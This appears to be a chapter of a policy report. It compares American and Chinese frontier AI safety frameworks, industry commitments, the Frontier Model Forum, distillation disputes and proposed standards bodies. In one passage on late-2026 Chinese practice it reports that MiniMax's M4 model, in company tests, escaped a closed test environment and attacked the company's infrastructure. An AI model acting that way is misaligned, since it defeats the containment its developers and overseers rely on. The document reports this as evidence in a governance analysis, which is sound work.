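A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still decides for itself which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. The leading American developers publish that decision in a frontier safety framework, along with the tests they run and what they will do if a model shows one of those abilities. Many Chinese developers have signed similar promises since 2024, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu still had no framework of their own in June 2026. DeepSeek published a risk policy about six months later.

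### What a framework contains

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger precautions. The thresholds cover dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The lower biology threshold applies to models that could help people make known weapons, and the higher one to models that could help them make novel weapons.

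Anthropic trains the public versions of its models to refuse questions such as how to make a virus, so asking them would reveal little about whether a new model has crossed the lower threshold. Testers therefore use a "helpful-only" version without that training, and give it extra software that helps it carry out long tasks. A human uplift trial tests the model more directly by giving some volunteers access to it and others only ordinary sources, then comparing how well the two groups do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that none had run such a trial for the flagship models it examined. The 2025 index had already criticised Anthropic for leaving one out.

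If the model crosses the threshold, Anthropic adds safeguards, such as filtering out dangerous requests and tightening security for the model's weights, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters. The policy also provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer and for outsiders to review the company's risk reports and check whether it followed its own procedures.

The thresholds are the weakest part of most frameworks. Companies rarely express them in numbers, so an outsider can't tell which test result would trigger stronger safeguards. A numerical rule might require stronger safeguards if novices using the model completed a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices without it. Anyone could then compare the published result with the rule. Without such a rule, the company decides what the result means, and it has an interest in selling the model.

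### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to a common set of commitments. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

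The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Samsung from South Korea. The only Chinese signer was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which the United States has since put on its Entity List. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The UK government added more organisations to the list of signers in February 2025.

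The strongest promise was that, in the extreme, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that May, welcomed the commitments but warned that a company could write a basically meaningless framework without anyone noticing. The post also regretted that the commitments did not address companies' internal use of powerful models before release. This gap remained two years later. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external tests related to internal use, and it disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

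### China's industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and, for a second time, Zhipu. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the commitments. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the signing.

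Singer found similar and sometimes identical wording in the two texts, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The comparison below uses the Seoul text and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Chinese alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Throughout a model's life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Throughout development and deployment |
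| Thresholds | Say when a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose that point, and check for breaches | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Response | Don't develop or deploy the model if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | Set out processes for identifying and reducing risks |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release or update, with priority for general reasoning and for uses such as health care, finance and law |
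| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" |
| Responsibility | Assign roles and enough resources | Name a leader and set up a specialised team |
| Publication | Publish a framework by the Paris summit and report on its implementation | Disclose safety measures and the model's abilities, limits and risks |
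| Outsiders | Explain what part, if any, they play in assessing risks and compliance | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders" |

The texts are closest on management and testing, and furthest apart on thresholds and responses. A Chinese signer has to define a baseline, but doesn't have to explain it, check whether a model has exceeded it or stop if it has. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found firm limits too restrictive while it was trying to reassure technology companies after an earlier crackdown. He also connects the line on open-source models to China's strength in them.

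The difference in publication affects how easily outsiders can check compliance. A company that signed the Seoul commitments and had not published a framework by February 2025 had clearly missed a deadline. Outsiders probably could not observe such a clear breach of the Chinese commitments.

A second version came out in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China abroad. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and it imposed no binding duties on developers.

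The new text, in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), added a clause on international cooperation and a promise to prevent AI abuse in high-risk situations. But it dropped a line from the 2024 version about assessing "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which was the closest the signers had come to a promise about losing control of a model. The new text still had no rule for stopping. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was absent from the second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

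### How nine developers score

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June for its 2026 index. It used 37 indicators, from published test results to whistleblower policies. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3.

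| Developer | Framework published | Grade for framework | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for current harms | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | D- | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | D- | F | C- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F | C- | 0.87 |
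| xAI | Yes | D | D- | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F | 0.33 |

The framework grade reflects how well a company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, plans its responses and assigns responsibility. The risk assessment grade covers the tests it has run, and the current harms grade covers safety benchmarks and its record of incidents. Meta and xAI both have frameworks but scored worse on current harms than Alibaba and Zhipu.

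The institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies told it, so companies lose marks for secrecy as well as for poor practice. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, but a developer that reports its tests to the government and tells the public nothing will still score badly. One indicator, outside the three areas in the table, measures a political position more than a safety practice. It records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

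### What Chinese developers have done

AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The institute's reviewers gave the company some credit for its safety team and its preparations for incidents, but called leaving extreme risks entirely to the government "complete passivity".

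Chinese developers also publish few test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and nine of those had results available by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests in private. Many of the 857 are probably small or minor versions that no American company would test thoroughly either, so the 3.6% share is less informative than it seems without a similar American count.

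The timing of publication is a bigger problem in China because many developers there release their models' weights. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release the weights of highly capable models. Anthropic can tighten a filter if it discovers a danger after release, but a developer can't recall weights it has published. Its tests are therefore useful only if it runs them before release.

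In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published the Chinese document most like an American framework. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and developers are supposed to suspend development or deployment of a model in the red zone. The laboratory has kept testing models against it, most recently in version 1.5 of the technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). This shows that Chinese researchers can write and apply a framework with a rule for stopping, though it doesn't commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to anything.

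CAICT tests commercial models but mostly doesn't name them in its results. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It found that one posed a controllable risk, three a low risk and nine a medium risk, so the other two presumably ranked higher. Customers can't avoid those two without knowing which they are, and their developers feel little public pressure to fix them.

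Chinese practice seems to have changed considerably in the second half of 2026, judging by headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia AI's risk-monitoring platform reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and the developer of the Kimi models restricted their use for cyberattacks.

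In December, the start-up MiniMax withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public release, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). In the company's own tests, M4 had broken published cryptographic schemes, escaped from a closed test environment and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure. MiniMax will offer the restricted abilities only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek's new policy, published the week before, sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

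Ma's article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in showing Chinese companies as responsible. But holding back part of a flagship model makes it less attractive to developers, who choose open models for what they can do, so it is better evidence of changed conduct than signing another commitment. Ma also names DeepSeek among the companies that now disclose their models in stages, which can include delaying the release of the weights. DeepSeek's written policy is too recent for anyone to know how strictly the company will apply it.

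### What American developers have kept and weakened

American developers have also accepted some costs. Anthropic lost sales in 2026 when it judged its Mythos model too dangerous for an unrestricted release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. It is hard to know how much Anthropic's safety framework influenced the decision, since a company without one might also have hesitated to sell such a tool to everybody.

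xAI's framework seems to have changed much less. In late 2025 a table from the Future of Life Institute (2025), based on the company's own survey answers, listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented. The institute's reviewers found in 2026 that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. They also found no defined decision-maker and no oversight body, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". This looks like symbolic adoption.

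Even the leading companies have weakened their promises to pause. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment and now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and its leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also retreated.

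Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, which is the problem in the safety game described earlier. The argument is serious, particularly for a company that thinks its competitors' models are more dangerous than its own. But if every company makes its pause depend on the others, each can cite another's conduct as a reason to continue. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

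The Seoul commitments make no exception for competitors' actions, so a company that continues past its threshold in response to competitors would be breaking its promise. If the company changed its framework first, that would be harder to call a breach, because the signers kept the right to revise their approach if they gave reasons.

### Summits, laws and imitation

Seven of the nine developers in the index signed at Seoul. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks. Meta published its first one in February 2025, days before the Paris deadline, and xAI published a draft. Amazon and Microsoft, which are not in the index, also published theirs that month. The deadline probably determined at least when these documents came out. Mistral and Zhipu signed the same promise but published nothing, and the summit had no way to compel them.

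Industry consortia, especially the Frontier Model Forum, probably helped American developers compare methods. But consortia can't explain the first frameworks, which individual companies wrote for themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind more likely followed Anthropic because they were imitating it and competing for a reputation as careful developers.

The five American companies published their frameworks before any American law required them to. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the versions then in use to between April and September 2025, and California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, at the end of September. The companies may have expected a law, since the state had debated a stricter bill the year before.

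The laws now make it much harder for them to stop publishing:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
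- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to meet binding duties in the AI Act. Signers agree to decide whether to develop, release or use a model according to whether its risks are acceptable, and to document who is responsible.

In December 2026 the White House also gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

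California's law lets the state enforce a developer's voluntary safety promises, but the developer still decides what to promise. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A developer that fears a penalty for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less, so requiring developers to publish their frameworks may encourage vaguer thresholds.

In China the state has been involved from the start. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots have had to register them with the government, a process that resembles licensing. They had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. The tests for registration cover political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a Chinese company can spend a good deal on compliance without testing whether its model could help make a weapon.

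The alliance's promises could still become law. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to a newer government-backed document on AI risks, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought might serve as a foundation for policy. A company that signs early may be trying to influence rules it expects to follow anyway.

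Foreign ideas had some influence too. Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace China's interest in extreme AI risks to a small group of its scientists in the late 2010s. International meetings, especially the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, then helped make the subject respectable in Chinese policy. They think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. The ideas spread through summits and personal contacts, and they seem to have changed what Chinese institutions discuss sooner than what companies do.

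The changes of late 2026 have several possible causes. Concordia AI reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological misuse as risks, and in October that China had introduced export controls on AI. MiniMax's decision to offer M4's restricted abilities only inside China would fit a concern with national security. Its model had also just attacked the company's own systems, which may have been enough to prompt it to act. DeepSeek uses the term "systemic risk", which also appears in the EU's code. This is weak evidence that access to the European market played a part.

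There is little sign that customers pushed developers to adopt these frameworks. Carmakers made their suppliers obtain ISO 14001 certificates, but a bank choosing a chatbot worries about leaked data and wrong answers. It has no particular reason to pay more for a model because the developer has set a threshold for biological weapons risk.

### Whether the promises mean the same thing

There is also evidence of convergence beyond the Seoul text. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, so some of the later similarity probably reflects concerns that both countries already had.

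That study compared written texts, and the "moderate" overlap it found left room for notable differences. When the researchers classified a passage differently, they settled the disagreement by discussion, and they did not calculate how often they had initially agreed. Two governments can also agree that AI should be reliable but test for different failures.

CAICT itself has observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political stability. A chatbot becomes safer in that political sense if it refuses to discuss a banned subject, though an American tester would not count this as an improvement. China Media Project's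 *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of this official view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", and that the Communist Party's aims limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do.

This is a good reason to ask what the tests covered before accepting a Chinese safety certificate, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers are indifferent to weapons or loss of control. A regulator can censor a model and also test whether it helps people make a virus. The Shanghai laboratory's work, the regulator's warning and MiniMax's tests all concern dangers that American frameworks cover.

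A deeper difference is who decides whether to halt a model. American frameworks began as companies' promises to restrain themselves, while Chinese developers have mostly left that decision to the state. The United States has moved some way towards the Chinese arrangement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Neither government has a settled process for such decisions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* found that no single American institution was clearly responsible for the evaluation or release of frontier models, and that China had a similar problem.

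The two countries' commitments now depend on each other more than they did at the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on the same terms, which everyone could verify. They have not said what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether a company had complied. The Chinese commitments share no threshold that could serve as the trigger, and most American thresholds are too vague for a Chinese developer to check.

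## Standards bodies led by US AI labs and China's alternatives

A joint pause would depend on thresholds that both American and Chinese developers accept, but they have no obvious place to agree on them. The leading American labs cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium whose six members are all American. Three of those members also plan to create a body that would set standards for testing models before release. China founded an intergovernmental AI organisation with 28 other countries in July 2026, but developers have no seats of their own in it.

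### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Members fund the Forum and oversee it through a board of their representatives, according to its *Our mission* page. It focuses on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

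Much of its work is public. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as red-teaming, thresholds and outside assessments. A brief on thresholds came out in February 2025, just before the deadline for the Seoul signers' frameworks. A July 2026 brief covers testing models in several languages for weapons and cyber risks. The advice is voluntary even for members, and a Chinese developer can follow it without joining.

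The members also share information that they don't publish. They signed an agreement on this in March 2025, 20 months after the launch. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page:

- weaknesses in a model, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around its safeguards;
- attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who may be responsible;
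- dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three types of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to improve their models' safety. This is better evidence of cooperation than the published briefs, because a company that reports a jailbreak may be showing competitors where its own model is weak. But the Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often companies report their worst problems.

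### Whether a Chinese developer could join

The admission criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page don't mention nationality. An applicant has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of these models and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them. It also needs safety processes that could delay or suspend a release, and a record of supporting safety research, including outside evaluations. Finally, it must take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

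Several Chinese companies could probably meet the technical requirement for membership. A frontier model here means one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. For example, a Chinese model released in December 2026 might only match the best American model from eight months earlier. It would still qualify if that American model outperformed everything widely deployed by December 2025.

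The safety requirements are harder to meet. Alibaba and Zhipu had published no framework by June 2026, so they would probably have failed them. DeepSeek's new risk policy might satisfy the rule on published guidelines. MiniMax's decision to withhold some of M4's abilities is also the kind of evidence the Forum asks for, since it suggests that safety tests can lead the company to hold back part of a release.

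An applicant's competitors make up the board, so they would probably have the final say on admission. It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has ever applied. America's xAI and France's Mistral weren't members in June 2026 either, so the absence of Chinese companies doesn't by itself prove that the Forum excludes them for being Chinese.

Export controls would limit what a Chinese member received. Members don't intend to publish the jailbreaks they share, so they might need a licence to send some of them to a company on the US Entity List, such as Zhipu, as with secret test questions. In his testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

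The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. This could let a Chinese company exchange some warnings without joining, although the same export rules would apply.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, calls the practice "authorized" if a company uses its own model or an open one whose licence permits it. Adversarial distillation, by contrast, often involves covert access and breaks the teacher's terms of use. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that people largely accept researchers' use of model outputs unless the researchers are trying to build a commercial competitor.

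The Forum objects on safety grounds that a student model can learn its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Suppose an American lab trains a model to find software flaws and to refuse to help anyone attack a hospital. If another company trains its own model only on the first model's answers about software flaws, its model learns the skill without the refusals. The company could add its own safeguards, but if it then publishes the model's weights, users can remove those safeguards.

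American labs also have a commercial objection to distillation, which lets a competitor benefit from research it didn't pay for. The two motives lead to the same policy, so it's hard to judge how much of the labs' concern is about safety.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation attempts. The Forum's brief two months earlier had referred to "malicious actors" without naming a country. By June, Meserole was warning Congress that "foreign rivals" could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, and that state-linked attackers could then use the results against the United States.

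On 8 September three US security agencies took up the complaint, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). At the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

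Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This is stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation, though an academic paper that uses American outputs may fall on the acceptable side of Toner's line.

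An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique when the two governments met in July.

Prominent American developers have also borrowed from Chinese companies by building products on their open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The comparison with Chinese borrowing is only partly fair, because a company that publishes its weights under a permissive licence has agreed to this use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

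Sharing warnings has not stopped distillation. Chinese developers turned to Google's Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. If the three companies had shared everything they knew, Google might have blocked the same customers sooner. But better sharing would help less against a developer that buys records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as harder to stop than direct attacks.

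### Whether the Forum can still bring rivals together

The Frontier Model Forum did not begin as a neutral meeting place. In its founding statement, it offered to support work by the G7, the OECD and a joint council of the United States and the European Union, none of which includes China. FIRST ended an existing partnership when it suspended Huawei. The Forum had no such partnership with Chinese developers to end, but the distillation dispute has given its members a new reason not to start one.

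A Chinese developer that joined now would help pay for a group that looks for evidence against Chinese developers, perhaps including itself. The American members could hardly discuss how they detect suspicious accounts in front of a company they suspected of running them. Each side might also doubt the other's safety warnings. A Chinese company, for example, might think an American competitor was exaggerating a model's danger to restrict access to it.

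The members could reduce this problem by discussing distillation only among themselves and setting up a separate channel for urgent dangers, such as a jailbreak that gets many companies' models to help with a biological weapon. A Chinese company could join that channel without learning how American labs protect their outputs. American lawyers would still have to check each exchange, and instructions for making a weapon might be too dangerous to send to any competitor. But a short warning that a type of safeguard had failed, with advice on testing for it, would reveal much less.

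### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful models before public release. He wanted it to have substantial funding, mostly from industry, so that it could hire excellent researchers and afford enough computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three had been in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

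Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, and join FINRA. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm generally can't do business with the public. The Commission reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

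*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight as well, but a draft White House order on this failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then planned to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without federal oversight by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

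The companies have not said how the authority would enforce its standards. If no law requires membership, a developer that dislikes a ruling can resign and keep selling its models, though it would lose some reputation and perhaps some customers. The authority would then resemble Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, more than FINRA, although certified auditors would make it harder for members to hide poor practice. The law could strengthen the authority later. For example, the American government could buy models only from members in good standing, or insurers could charge other developers more.

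Government oversight would also help address the complaint that the largest labs are writing rules for their competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His concern is reasonable, because a test that costs millions of dollars would burden a start-up far more than Google. A public agency that approved the rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for FINRA, could reject rules that protected the founding labs but did little to reduce risk. But it might not protect foreign companies as carefully as American ones.

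The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised stronger internal controls and independent audits. The headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes these commitments as only morally binding. The accord includes xAI, which is outside the Forum, but not Amazon or Microsoft, so no single body covers even all the American companies.

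Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation. But even he, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought it left important questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. The White House wants developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December, so an authority that certified auditors would have work from the start, whether or not it could punish anyone.

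### Why expulsion would not reach a Chinese developer

Even with the full backing of American law, FINRA's main penalty, expulsion from the market, works only on firms that want to sell in the United States. Suppose an American and a Chinese AI developer each earn $100 million a year and would save $10 million by skipping a safety test. The American developer earns $60 million in the United States, and the Chinese developer earns $2 million there. If a similar authority for AI expelled both from the American market for skipping the test, the American developer would lose $50 million overall, while the Chinese developer would gain $8 million. The American developer would therefore run the test, but the Chinese developer would skip it even if it was certain to be caught.

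FINRA faces the same limit, but it matters less in finance because a Shanghai broker who cheats Chinese customers harms mostly those customers. If a Shanghai developer releases a model that helps someone make a virus, the victims could be anywhere.

Open models create a further difficulty because an American business can download a Chinese model's weights and run them without buying anything from the developer. To keep such a model out, Congress would have to restrict the American companies that use it or the cloud services that host it. That might stop large companies from using the model, but criminals and everyone outside the United States could still get the weights.

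A larger group of countries would have more influence. Stan notes that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. If these governments all required the same tests, a Chinese developer that wanted to sell abroad would have much more than $2 million to lose. They haven't agreed to do so, and even if they did, only Beijing could make a developer that sold just in China run the tests.

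### On whose terms China would take part

American labs want Chinese developers to follow any agreement to slow down, but they have tended to look to the US government and its allies to write the rules. In his September essay, Amodei described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. That view supports starting with an agreement among democracies, which already share some intelligence, trust one another more, and might not want the Chinese government to learn which safeguards had failed. But an agreement without China could not produce the joint pause that Anthropic has endorsed.

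OpenAI has asked Washington to lead a global effort to set standards for AI systems that improve themselves. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council, where China has a permanent seat. A US-led standard could still be open to any company willing to follow it. Chinese developers could then take part, but on terms their main competitors had helped write.

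China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay within two days, condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal seat where AI standards are set. The demand has precedent, since China and the United States each have one vote in ISO's AI committee, and China's standards body is an equal partner in 3GPP.

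An equal say for China would be harder to arrange in an AI authority run by companies, where no government has a seat. The authority could instead give Chinese developers the same votes as American ones. Beijing has accepted this arrangement at 3GPP, the mobile telecoms standards body, where Huawei and Ericsson represent themselves. But 3GPP's members mostly argue about how phones should work, while members of the AI authority could delay one another's best products. American labs would be reluctant to give Alibaba a vote on whether to delay theirs.

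### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. WAICO is based in Shanghai and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

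Chinese President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the concerns of developing countries and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. These countries have a real grievance, because they will use AI but seldom influence how companies develop it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

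Xinhua, China's state news agency, stresses WAICO's commitment to the UN Charter. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes the organisation as an attempt to shape global governance outside the UN system. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a separate organisation can endorse the Charter while giving China, its host, more influence than it has at the UN.

WAICO's announced aims are broad and don't specify which tests a developer should run or when it should stop. Xi promised better "application standards" at the same conference, but he was describing China's own policy. It is unclear whether WAICO will write technical standards. If it does, its members could require them in public contracts, which would give both Chinese and American companies that sell in those countries a reason to follow them. The standards could then spread through trade, as ISO 14001 did.

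WAICO's members could also influence ISO standards by voting together. If 60 countries voted on a draft AI standard, 16 votes against would block it. That is just over half the number of WAICO's founding members. However, some of them may not take part in ISO's AI work, and each country voting no would have to give a technical reason. WAICO's members have shown no sign yet of planning to vote together. If they did so, American labs would have another reason to keep their standards out of ISO.

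### A club that admits others later, or an open body from the start

A small group can usually agree faster. Even American companies under the same government needed 20 months after launching the Forum to sign an agreement on confidential information. With Chinese members, they would also have had to satisfy a second government and its secrecy laws. A small group can also try out a test, find its faults and replace it before asking others to adopt it. American nuclear operators had nearly a decade to do this with peer reviews before WANO existed.

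AI developers may not have a decade. The founders of a standards body also have less reason to admit others once membership helps them win customers. Companies that join late have to accept rules they didn't write, and Beijing has already signalled that it won't like this. When ISO rejected China's Wi-Fi security standard, China kept using it at home. A Chinese developer given a finished American standard for dangerous-capability tests might likewise prefer a Chinese one, or use its American origin as an excuse to adopt none.

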